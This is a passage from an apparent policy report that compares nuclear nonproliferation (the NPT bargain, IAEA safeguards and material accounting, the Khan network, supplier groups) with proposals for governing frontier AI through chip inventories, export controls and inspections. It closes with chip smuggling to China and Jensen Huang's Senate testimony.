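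O'Keefe recognizes that a country might take the benefits and then leave the group, keeping the chips or model weights it had received. India's case suggests that the form of the benefit matters. Chips keep working after a country breaks its promise, as the heavy water did, and a copied model lasts even longer. Access to a model on the supplier's own servers is the safest benefit to share, because the supplier can cut it off within minutes. For the same reason, recipients have the most cause to distrust it. The United States agreed in 1963 to fuel India's Tarapur power station for 30 years, but a 1978 American law stopped the supply.

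*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on Article III of the NPT. Members would sell large numbers of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that an international agency had found to be following its safety rules. Such chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips, so most trade in electronics would continue as before. A register of who owns them could begin with reports from just six companies. Belfield argues that a country that lost its supply would fall behind, because stockpiled chips soon go out of date.

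Belfield expects the same complaint that the NPT has always faced, that it divides the world into haves and have-nots. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which buy many advanced chips, might resent having to earn them. Hatz discusses a third scheme, NPT+, that is openly based on this division. A few leading powers would keep advanced AI, agree on norms for using it, and share the benefits with everyone else. Because the scheme would not limit what these powers build, they would need to inspect one another less than under a cap, but it would also do little to reduce the danger of a race between them.

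American policy has moved towards selling access, with less emphasis on safety conditions. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into tiers, with different limits on how many advanced chips each could buy. The Trump administration withdrew it two days before it was due to take effect, according to NIPP, an American defence think tank. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended keeping some form of tiers and using chips as leverage in deals with undecided countries. CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, suggested offering partners useful AI applications so that they would feel less need for their own frontier computing. Nuclear suppliers had a similar hope when they sold enriched fuel, since a country with a dependable supply has less reason to build an enrichment plant.

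Access appeals to governments. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) reports that Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led AI framework within 48 hours of each other in January. But a government that wants to sell more chips has a reason to attach lenient conditions, as the United States did to its early reactor exports.

### What the leading powers would have to settle first

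Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues argue in RAND's *Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance* (2025) that even a well-designed bargain may come too early. In Hatz's account of their work, the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both saw an advantage in stopping the further spread of nuclear weapons. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability in AI would mean and what they would gain from restraint.

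The history mostly supports them. By the mid-1960s each superpower could destroy the other, and neither wanted its allies to have bombs they might use without permission. The Soviet Union particularly wanted to keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands. However, the superpowers did not need to agree on limits for themselves first. The NPT, which they signed in 1968, let them go on building weapons, and their first treaty on missiles came four years later.

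The United States and China might therefore agree to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, or from countries with no safety rules, before they agree to any limits on each other. The obstacle is that Chinese companies win users and influence abroad by giving away their models' weights, whereas the Soviet Union gained nothing by handing out bombs. China would have to decide that the danger of releasing weights outweighs that advantage, and American companies that publish weights would have to accept the same judgement.

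### Covering only the frontier

More than a billion people use AI, mostly for ordinary work and study. A country that lost its nuclear imports could burn coal for electricity, but one without advanced chips might fall behind in almost every industry. This makes access to AI a more valuable reward than a reactor was, but it also makes it more worthwhile to smuggle chips or learn to make them.

Open-weight models are a more serious problem for the bargain. Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere. If free models slightly behind the frontier are good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies, countries have less reason to accept conditions in return for better ones. A supplier also has no control over a model once somebody has downloaded it, whereas Canada could at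 least refuse India further help with its reactors.

The reply is that the bargain need only cover the frontier. O'Keefe would leave any model without seriously dangerous abilities to each country's own law, and Belfield's agreement would restrict only the chips needed in bulk for the largest projects. Nearly all of those billion people would notice no difference. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, similarly argues that nuclear-style governance may suit AI that is very dangerous, takes large resources and depends on equipment inspectors can monitor. For AI that is dangerous but easy to get, Vermeer suggests looking at how governments and scientists have handled genetic engineering.

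This reply is right about the burden on ordinary users, but other developers soon catch up with the frontier. Open-weight developers have trailed it by several months, and better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed to match it. India took 14 years to get from a working reactor to a nuclear test, while a restriction on frontier AI might delay other countries by less than a year. Even that delay could be useful, for example by giving defenders time to find and fix software flaws with a new model before attackers have one as good.

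To last longer than that, the bargain would have to include every developer close to the frontier and set its limit above the level of models that are already public. A single developer outside the bargain could raise that limit for everyone by publishing a stronger model. So the case for covering only the frontier still depends on an agreement between the United States and China.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that countries keep the AI applications that are safe today and all stop developing more dangerous systems. Smaller developers could then catch up only to the point where the leaders had stopped. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, has a similar aim and cites the NPT among its precedents. But the NPT let five countries keep their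 bombs and build more, which is a large part of why they supported it. A halt would require the United States and China to give up what they are competing for.

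## IAEA safeguards: accounting for nuclear material

The NPT requires its non-nuclear members to accept safeguards, the IAEA's checks that they are not using civilian nuclear material for bombs. Safeguards are mostly bookkeeping. Each country reports how much uranium and plutonium it has, and inspectors compare the report with what they can count, weigh and measure. Bookkeeping can show that declared material is missing, but not that a country has material it never declared.

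### From declaration to annual conclusion

The operator of a nuclear plant records all nuclear material that enters and leaves, and the government sends the figures to the IAEA, along with the plant's design. About once a year the operator takes inventory of all the material on site, and inspectors check the count.

At a power station the uranium is in solid fuel assemblies, which inspectors can count. Used fuel stored under water gives off a blue glow, so an inspector with a special viewer can tell it from a dummy. Plants that handle powders, gases or liquids are harder to check. Inspectors there weigh a selection of containers, measure their radiation and send small samples to the agency's laboratory.

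Between visits, the agency relies on seals and cameras. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, but doesn't prevent it. Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cloths to collect microscopic particles left by enrichment and reprocessing. The isotopes in these particles can show, for example, that a plant has enriched uranium further than its owner declared.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) divides the agency's evidence into three types: what the country reports, what inspectors collect, and other information such as published sources and tips from other governments. Analysts compare the three, so a false declaration has to be consistent with all three to go unnoticed.

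The agency then draws yearly conclusions about individual countries. According to the IAEA, it did so for 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards in 2024. The other 15 had an outdated agreement, meant for countries with very little nuclear material, that excuses them from most reporting and inspection. Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* (2025) reports that only 75 states received the strongest finding, that all their nuclear material was in peaceful use. For 92 others, the agency could confirm this only for the material they had declared.

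### How much, and how soon

Inspectors aim to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly enough material for one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines these amounts and gives estimates of how long a country would need to turn each material into bomb parts. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, gives the agency's timeliness goals for how soon it hopes to detect a loss.

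| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Same | One month |
| Plutonium in used fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

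The conversion times apply to a country that has already built the factories and tested the other parts of the bomb. Such a country could turn stolen plutonium metal into bomb parts in ten days or less, well within the one-month detection goal. The eight-kilogram threshold may also be too high, since India's first device used about six kilograms.

### When the error is bigger than a bomb

After each stocktaking, the operator and the inspectors calculate the "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

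MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the stock at the beginning of the period, X is what came in, Y is what went out, and PE is the stock at the end. If a store starts with 100 kilograms, receives 50, ships 30 and then holds 119, one kilogram is missing.

Material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero for fuel assemblies and other countable items. It is almost never zero in a plant that handles liquids or powders, because every measurement has some error and material sticks to the pipes. The IAEA safeguards glossary gives the expected error as about 0.2% for uranium enrichment and 1% for plutonium reprocessing.

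One per cent sounds small, but Japan's long-delayed Rokkasho plant was designed to reprocess 800 tonnes of used fuel a year, containing about 7,480 kilograms of plutonium. The typical error in a year's accounts would then be 75 kilograms, or more than nine significant quantities. If inspectors want no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm, they can raise one only when the shortfall exceeds 1.645 times the typical error, or 123 kilograms. To have a 95% chance of setting off that alarm, the real loss must be twice as large:

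3.29 × 0.01 × 7,480 ≈ 246 kilograms

The 246 kilograms would be enough for more than 30 bombs. If someone took only eight kilograms over the year, the chance of an alarm would rise from 5% to about 6%. Marvin Miller of MIT calculated the 246-kilogram figure in 1990. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) found no sign that the 1% error had shrunk since then.

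More frequent accounts would make smaller losses detectable. In one week the plant would process only about 144 kilograms of plutonium, and if the errors shrank in proportion, the smallest detectable loss would fall to about five kilograms. But a full stocktaking takes about a week, so operators have to estimate what is in the pipes while the plant is running. Seals and cameras partly compensate for the limits of accounting, though Kuperman and colleagues point out that they cannot monitor every pipe, valve and tank.

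These problems have occurred in practice. By 1994 the operator of a fuel plant at Tokai in Japan could not account for about 69 kilograms of plutonium, much of it probably powder stuck inside the equipment. The agency wanted the operator to cut the equipment open, and the operator agreed only after a campaign group made the shortfall public. Cleaning and replacing the equipment cost $100 million and reduced the shortfall to less than ten kilograms. At Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, a broken pipe leaked liquid containing 190 kilograms of plutonium for about eight months before the plant's material accountants noticed the loss, ahead of the safety staff.

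No one has shown that a country diverted any of this plutonium, but the accounts alone could not rule it out. Nuclear power stations don't have this problem, and far more countries have nuclear power stations than reprocess fuel.

### Checking for what nobody declared

The agency distinguishes between checking that a declaration is correct and checking that it is complete. Accounting deals mainly with correctness. Until the 1990s inspectors concentrated on declared plants. In Iraq they regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre while secret weapons work went on in other buildings there.

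After the Gulf War exposed that work, the agency drew up the Additional Protocol of 1997, an extra agreement that countries can choose to accept. Countries that accept it must also declare uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors get "complementary access" to more places, often at a day's notice, and can take environmental samples there. From 2019, inspectors on such visits found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared sites in Iran, according to the IAEA, though Israel had publicly pointed to one of them the year before.

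By June 2025, 144 states had a protocol in force and 47 states with safeguards agreements did not, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). To plan inspections, the agency's analysts now list a country's possible routes to a significant quantity and estimate how long each would take. The agency gives the most attention to the shortest routes and those using the most sensitive material.

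Kuperman and colleagues object that this approach lets the agency inspect a country's declared plants less often once it concludes that the country has no secret ones. The rationale is that the country would have nowhere to process stolen material, but this fails if inspectors have missed a secret plant or if the country sends the material abroad. Lyman adds that the agency's own head of safeguards conceded that the protocol could not guarantee finding every hidden site.

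### Who found the secret programmes

| Case | What the country hid | Who found out first, and how | The IAEA's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, before 1991 | Several attempts to enrich uranium | A defector told the United States about the largest one after the Gulf War | Missed it for years, then uncovered most of it with special UN powers |
| North Korea, 1992 | Plutonium it had not declared | The IAEA, from samples taken at the reprocessing plant | Asked to see two waste sites; North Korea refused |
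| South Africa, 1993 | Six bombs, by then dismantled | Soviet satellites saw a test site in 1977; the president announced the bombs in 1993 | Had no access to the weapons plants before 1991; later checked the records and material |
| Iran, 2002 | An enrichment plant and a heavy-water plant | An exiled opposition group announced them; Western intelligence probably knew already | Inspected in 2003 and found undeclared enriched uranium |
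| Libya, 2003 | Centrifuges and a bomb design | American and British spies who had penetrated its supplier | Heard in December 2003, then verified the dismantling |
| Syria, 2007 | A nearly finished reactor | Israeli intelligence, from photographs; Israel then bombed it | Visited in 2008 and found uranium particles |

The agency was first in only one of these six cases. South Africa should hardly count against it, because the country joined the NPT only in 1991, after dismantling its bombs. Al Ramiah and colleagues credit the agency with uncovering Iran's undeclared enrichment, but the opposition group had announced the site months before inspectors saw it. The agency contributed by establishing what Iran had done there.

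The North Korean case shows how much sample analysis can reveal. One plutonium isotope decays into the element americium with a half-life of about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows when someone last purified the plutonium. North Korea said it had separated plutonium once, in 1990. The samples suggested it had done so on several occasions, so it probably had more plutonium than it had admitted.

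The Syrian case took much longer to resolve and required a change of government in Damascus. After inspectors visited several sites in August 2026, the agency concluded that the former government had been building a reactor, according to ABC News' *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). Arab News' *IAEA reports 73 tonnes of undeclared Syrian uranium at Deir el-Zour* (2026) reports that inspectors found 73 tonnes of undeclared natural uranium metal, or about seven significant quantities, which the agency sets at ten tonnes each. The agency's board formally closed the case that September, 19 years after the bombing, according to Al-Monitor's *UN watchdog formally ends probe into Assad-era nuclear sites* (2026).

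The table probably understates the effect of safeguards, since it leaves out any government that decided against diverting declared material because inspectors would notice. Iraq is a partial example. It left the highly enriched uranium in its inspected reactor fuel alone and spent years trying to make its own in secret, which was slower and far more expensive. But after invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash plan to take the uranium from the fuel and build one bomb before inspectors could respond.

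### Three thousand visits and no police

In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, took nearly 1,000 samples, bought more than 2,800 satellite images and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also kept nearly 1,400 cameras running. Its regular safeguards budget in the mid-2020s was roughly €160 million a year.

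The IAEA cannot force its way into a building, fine a government or seize material. Its board of 35 governments can declare that a country has broken its agreement and report it to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a penalty. The agency can also request a "special inspection" of an undeclared site, but the country can refuse, as North Korea did in 1993. Even a declared site may stay closed to inspectors. In November 2026, Iran had still not let them into an enrichment plant it had declared the year before (Al-Monitor, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

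### Who wants an IAEA for AI

Shortly after Sam Altman's Senate testimony in May 2023, OpenAI's leaders outlined an IAEA for AI, an international body that could inspect and audit AI projects above some level of capability or computing power and restrict how they released their systems. UN Secretary-General Guterres backed a similar agency the next month but said that only member states could create it. OpenAI's version would be stronger than the IAEA, which cannot stop a country from running a reactor that the agency considers unsafe.

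Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, says such an agency would need access and credibility. Inspectors would know where the largest data centres were, check that no chips or model weights were leaving them, and audit the systems inside against agreed standards. Governments would have to trust their findings, which would require an international staff that kept to the facts. Brundage supports the idea but cites Iran as a warning, because war broke out there even though few people doubted the IAEA's main findings.

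In its survey of these proposals, *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out another limit, that governments rather than the IAEA control nuclear exports. An AI agency would likewise have to persuade governments to cut off a rule-breaker's chips.

*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) proposes a new inspectorate for AI instead of giving the job to the IAEA. Its review of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties found that bilateral treaties nearly always let the parties inspect each other, while about half of the mechanisms in multilateral treaties used an institution's inspectors. The new inspectorate would continuously monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing. Unusual readings would automatically trigger inspections, because governments are often unwilling to accuse a country with a powerful ally.

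Automatic triggers would avoid that problem but bring back the problem at Rokkasho. A system that monitored 1,000 data centres with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 50 false alarms in each round of checks. Inspectors would need a way to decide which alarms to ignore, and governments would argue about that too.

Staffing AI inspections would also be difficult. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at the IAEA and its chemical weapons counterpart at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) explains that this matters more for AI because inspectors need to be about as capable as the developers to judge what a model can do, whereas an inspector can weigh plutonium without knowing how to build a bomb. Brundage hopes that trustworthy AI auditors could do some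 of this work, though inspectors would then have to check the auditors.

### Which of the 24 tools carry over

Krawec takes a narrower approach and examines 24 tools that the agency uses to evaluate countries. For each one, Krawec looks for a counterpart in the development of models and another in the control of compute, then considers how hard it would be technically and politically, whether it needs international cooperation, and how soon it could start. Three tools show the range:

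| IAEA tool | AI counterpart | Feasibility | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database of published information | Public database of model releases, patents, chip shipments and the like | High | Researchers could build it without anyone's permission |
| Voluntary reports beyond a country's legal duties | Companies publish more about compute use, audits and misuse | Medium | Companies have to be willing |
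| Itemised list of nuclear material | Confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre | Low | Somebody needs the power to demand it |

The IAEA's database collects news, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day, and software tags each item by country and estimates its relevance. Analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day correcting the entries. A similar database for tracking AI development would be cheap, and making it public would let outsiders compare companies' statements with what they had bought or said elsewhere.

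Many of the other tools depend on measuring nuclear material, and the more directly a tool does this, the less of it applies to AI. Neutron counters and dust samples have no equivalent for a model's weights. The easiest tools to copy are therefore the ones the IAEA uses to supplement its accounts, while the inventory at the centre of the system gets a low rating.

Krawec calls the hardware list conceptually sound but marks it down because it would need a central international authority. This seems too strict, since the United States could pass a law requiring such lists from its own data centres, and other countries could do the same. A national list would not reassure China, but a later agency could build on it.

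### What a chip inventory could show

Chips have one large advantage over plutonium for an accountant, which is that they come in whole numbers. Each can carry a serial number, so inspectors could treat them like fuel assemblies, where MUF should be zero. Take a data centre that starts the year with 100,000 chips, receives 8,000, removes 3,000 and ends with 104,200:

(100,000 + 8,000 − 3,000) − 104,200 = 800

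In a year, 800 missing chips could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, if each sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second (about 1.26 × 10²² a year). That makes 800 a reasonable "significant quantity" of chips for now. The IAEA's figure for plutonium, eight kilograms, has stayed the same for decades because the physics has not changed, but the figure for chips would have to fall. If better algorithms kept halving the compute needed every eight months, then two years from now 100 chips could train an equally capable model in the same time, and faster chips would lower the number further.

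An inventory would also need a trustworthy starting point. Brundage thinks computing supply chains are easier to monitor than nuclear ones, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Inspectors could compare sales records with what data centres report. This would work better for new chips than for the millions already sold, some of them to smugglers. The IAEA had to work through years of South African production records to judge whether the country had declared all its enriched uranium.

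The glossary's list of ways to cheat applies fairly well to AI chips. An owner could report working chips as scrap, borrow chips from another site on the day of the count, or put dummy chips in the racks. Inspectors could respond by requiring proof of destruction, visiting sites simultaneously and running a quick test on randomly chosen chips, all of which a competent auditor could do. Chips inside vehicles and weapons would be much harder to count, and Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules on such devices.

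Chips that are no longer in the records are a bigger problem, because they emit no radiation. Uranium dust can reveal a site years after the equipment has gone, but a room that once held 800 AI chips looks like any other room. While running, those chips would draw about a megawatt, no more than a large office building. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts the options by how much help inspectors get from the suspected country. Satellites would be of little use for a site this small, and inspectors would probably need a tip from a spy or an employee first, as they did in most of the nuclear cases.

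MIRI's *Summary* (2026) lists what governments would need to know to check limits on AI: where the chips are, how their owners use them, and what the resulting models can do. Even a perfect inventory of chips would cover only the first, and checks on the other two would run into commercial secrecy. The IAEA faced this problem at an enrichment plant in Brazil in 2004, where inspectors found much of the equipment hidden behind walls and covers that the government said protected industrial secrets. Brazil and the agency reached a compromise later that year, but Brazil was hiding the design of a centrifuge, while an AI company would be protecting almost everything that gives it an advantage.

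Model weights cannot be accounted for in this way, because copying a model removes neither the original nor any chips, whereas stealing plutonium reduces the amount in the store. An inspector could check who had access to the weights and whether large files had left the building. If a copy got out anyway, the chip inventory would only help inspectors find the large numbers of chips needed to run it widely.

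## Export controls and the Khan network

Export controls are meant to stop a country from getting nuclear material or the machines that make it, while safeguards track the material once a country has it. Export controls work only if the main suppliers agree not to sell, and the first attempt at such an agreement involved just two governments.

### Cornering the uranium market

In June 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill set up the Combined Development Trust to buy uranium and thorium outside their own territories. General Groves chaired it. The richest known uranium mine was Shinkolobwe in the Belgian Congo, and that September Belgium gave the two countries first claim on its ore. Sweden, which had large deposits of low-grade ore, refused an exclusive deal in 1945 but promised to control its exports. British and American control of the known rich ore helps explain why Groves predicted that the Soviet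 Union would take twenty years to build a bomb.

The plan to monopolize uranium covered only known deposits, and hardly anyone had looked for uranium before the war because it had few uses. The Soviet Union took over old mining districts in Czechoslovakia and East Germany and sent tens of thousands of people to dig there. American demand also undermined the monopoly. In 1948 the Atomic Energy Commission began guaranteeing prices for ore, which set off a uranium rush in the American West, and South African gold mines later extracted uranium from their waste. Governments then concentrated on controlling the plants that turn uranium into bomb material.

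### The supplier groups

The NPT's rule on exports does not list the equipment it covers. In 1971 a group of suppliers began meeting under a Swiss official, Claude Zangger, to write a list. The group, known as the Zangger Committee, published it in 1974. It is called the "trigger list" because selling anything on it triggers a requirement for safeguards.

France sold nuclear equipment but had not joined the NPT, so it stayed outside the committee. After India's test, seven suppliers, including France and the Soviet Union, formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). In guidelines published in 1978, the group asked members to be cautious about selling enrichment and reprocessing plants, even under safeguards. In 1992, after inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret purchases, the group added a second list for dual-use goods such as precision machine tools. Its members also agreed to supply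 trigger-list goods to non-nuclear countries only if those countries accepted safeguards on all their nuclear work.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group now has 48 members but no treaty or inspectors, and each government applies the rules through its own law. If one member refuses a sale, the others are supposed to consult it before selling the same thing. The group decides by consensus, which makes the rules hard to loosen unless a powerful member pushes for the change.

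In 2008 the United States pushed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to make an exception for India, which could not meet the group's 1992 rule. India offered to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards and repeated its pledge not to test. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand resisted at first but eventually agreed. Critics objected that imported fuel would free India's own uranium for bombs. The exception also made it harder to refuse others, and China went on to supply more reactors to Pakistan. India applied to join the group in 2016, but China has used the consensus rule to keep it out.

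### From a Dutch office to Kahuta

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took a job in Amsterdam in 1972 with a contractor to Urenco. British, Dutch and West German partners had founded Urenco the year before to sell uranium enrichment, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*. After India's nuclear test in 1974, Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his help. That autumn his employer sent him to Urenco's plant at Almelo for 16 days to help translate German design documents into Dutch.

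Dutch officials grew suspicious of Khan in 1975, and his employer moved him to other work. In December he went to Pakistan and did not come back. He had copied centrifuge designs and collected the names of Urenco's suppliers. Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister at the time, said thirty years later that the CIA had asked his government not to arrest Khan, so that the agency could watch him.

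Khan's agents then ordered parts from European firms, often through front companies. Many of the sales were legal because the trigger list covered equipment specially designed for enrichment, and officials in some countries decided that individual parts did not qualify. The Zangger Committee added a detailed list of centrifuge parts only in 1984, when Khan's plant at Kahuta was already enriching uranium.

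### Selling the machines on

Khan and his suppliers later turned this purchasing network into a sales business. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) traces centrifuge technology from the Netherlands to Pakistan and on to Libya, Iran and North Korea.

Iran bought drawings and sample parts in 1987 and more in the mid-1990s. North Korea received about two dozen centrifuges, according to Pakistan's former president, Pervez Musharraf. Many analysts think it got them partly in exchange for missile technology, which Pakistan denies. Libya placed the largest order, for 10,000 centrifuges, and also received a bomb design.

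Khan could not supply that many machines from Pakistan. His associates had parts made at workshops in countries with weaker controls and shipped them through Dubai. One workshop was in Malaysia, and the company that ran it said it thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Malaysia did not belong to the NSG, and its police found that the company had broken no Malaysian law.

### Exposure and Resolution 1540

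American and British intelligence had penetrated the network by about 2000 but let it run so that they could learn how far it reached. Libya kept receiving equipment in the meantime. In October 2003 the authorities diverted a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, to Italy and seized the centrifuge parts it was carrying from the Malaysian workshop to Libya. Libya, already in secret talks with Britain and the United States, announced that December that it was giving up its weapons programme.

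Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004. Musharraf pardoned him the next day and kept him under house arrest for five years, but never let foreign investigators question him. Courts in several countries convicted a few of his associates and gave most of them light sentences.

In April 2004 the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which requires every country to outlaw trafficking in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by private groups, and to control exports of the materials needed to make them. The NSG's rules had applied only to countries that chose to join. A committee collects reports on what countries have done but cannot punish those that do little. Malaysia passed a law on strategic exports in 2010.

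### Delay, cost and Kemp's objection

In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp argues that governments rely too much on controlling technology. After reviewing the history of twenty countries, Kemp concludes that nearly any country could build a basic centrifuge, a 1960s design, without foreign help or materials that exporters can control. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), Kemp found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with very few people and resources, and that access to technology stopped being a real constraint in the 1970s and 1980s. Countries' engineering had improved by then, while the machine had stayed the same. Kemp wants governments to pay more attention to why countries want the bomb.

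Khan had customers, which suggests that some governments found centrifuges hard to make. Iran bought its first designs in 1987 and began enriching uranium at Natanz only in 2006, although diplomacy accounts for part of the gap. Libya spent years and tens of millions of dollars, and told inspectors it had never put uranium into its centrifuges. Kemp is probably right that a competent programme can make centrifuges easily, but many governments were not competent at this, and export controls made their mistakes slower and more expensive to fix.

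Buying abroad also exposed countries' secret nuclear programmes. In 1978 Britain learned of Pakistan's plans partly from its orders for electrical equipment, and spies found Libya's programme through its supplier. Such detection may be the most useful thing export controls achieved. But it works only against countries that need to import, and Kemp stresses that a secret home-grown centrifuge programme is enormously hard to detect.

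### Controls on AI chips since 2022

The supply of AI chips is more concentrated than the supply of centrifuge parts was. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, and TSMC makes them using ASML's machines. Belfield counts one to three companies at many steps in the chip supply chain, compared with six to 59 makers of each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list.

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has changed its rules on sales to China several times:

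| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them need a licence |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits, which also cover Chinese-headquartered companies in other countries |
| April 2025 | Licences for the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia made for China; Washington relents in July |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review, instead of presumed refusal, for the H200 and similar chips |
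| November 2026 | Licences for sales to five more countries, and for data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies |

When BIS (2023) tightened the controls, it said they were meant to restrict China's ability to modernise its armed forces. The NSG, by contrast, included both superpowers from the start. A closer precedent is CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies kept advanced technology from the Soviet bloc until 1994.

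The policy has changed direction over time. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows H200 sales if, among other conditions, Chinese buyers get no more than half as many as American buyers and an independent American laboratory tests a sample. The Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that this could permit sales of up to a million chips. By November, only about 40,000 had reached mainland China, according to Grunewald's *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026).

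The November rule deals with routes around the controls. It requires licences for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exclusion for qualifying American-headquartered buyers. BIS (2026) says it also brings the rules on remote access closer to those on shipping chips. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, suppliers need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of computing on BIS's performance scale. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is:

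12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The limit is just under the 800 chips that could reach the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in a year, so it is strict enough to affect serious developers, provided someone can detect when a data centre exceeds it.

### How many chips got through

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing power, and enough for six simultaneous training runs of 100,000 chips each.

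The estimate combines two methods. One adds up chips that have allegedly gone missing, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of dealers in China by their likely sales. Both involve a lot of guesswork. Two disputed or unproven cases account for almost nine-tenths of the computing power alleged to be missing. The assumption that about a quarter of smuggling is detected is based partly on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

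Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. CNAS (2025) found 132 advertisements for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Dealers can advertise these chips because selling them is legal inside China, according to Epoch AI. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 makes countries responsible for stopping nuclear smuggling networks like Khan's, but no similar rule covers chips.

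The best-known case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and rented many of them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Renting was generally legal at the time. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, it could not find about 50,000 of the chips. Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

Kondi's *Covert Compute* (2026) also identifies purchases by Chinese universities as a route. CBS News (2026) found that two California companies buying Nvidia's most advanced chips had Chinese owners, and US rules do not prohibit sales to Chinese firms inside the United States. Ansari points out that the controls rely on someone being able to check where chips go and who uses them after the sale, but provide no way to do so.

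### Huang before the Senate

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of smuggling. But on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first acknowledgement that advanced chips had reached China through smuggling.

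Huang (2026) wrote in *Statement of Jensen Huang* that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. He described new tracking technology and a new compliance chief, but said no company could stop smuggling alone. Senators also asked about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang said he had not believed she was a spy and had given her no confidential information.

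He did not say how many chips had gone missing. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) considers this the most important question and calls the affair a massive compliance failure. Megaspeed ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash, then bought billions of dollars' worth of chips. Nvidia reportedly put it on a "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. Like Megaspeed's suppliers, the European firms that sold to Khan's front companies had reasons to question their buyers but also reasons not to.

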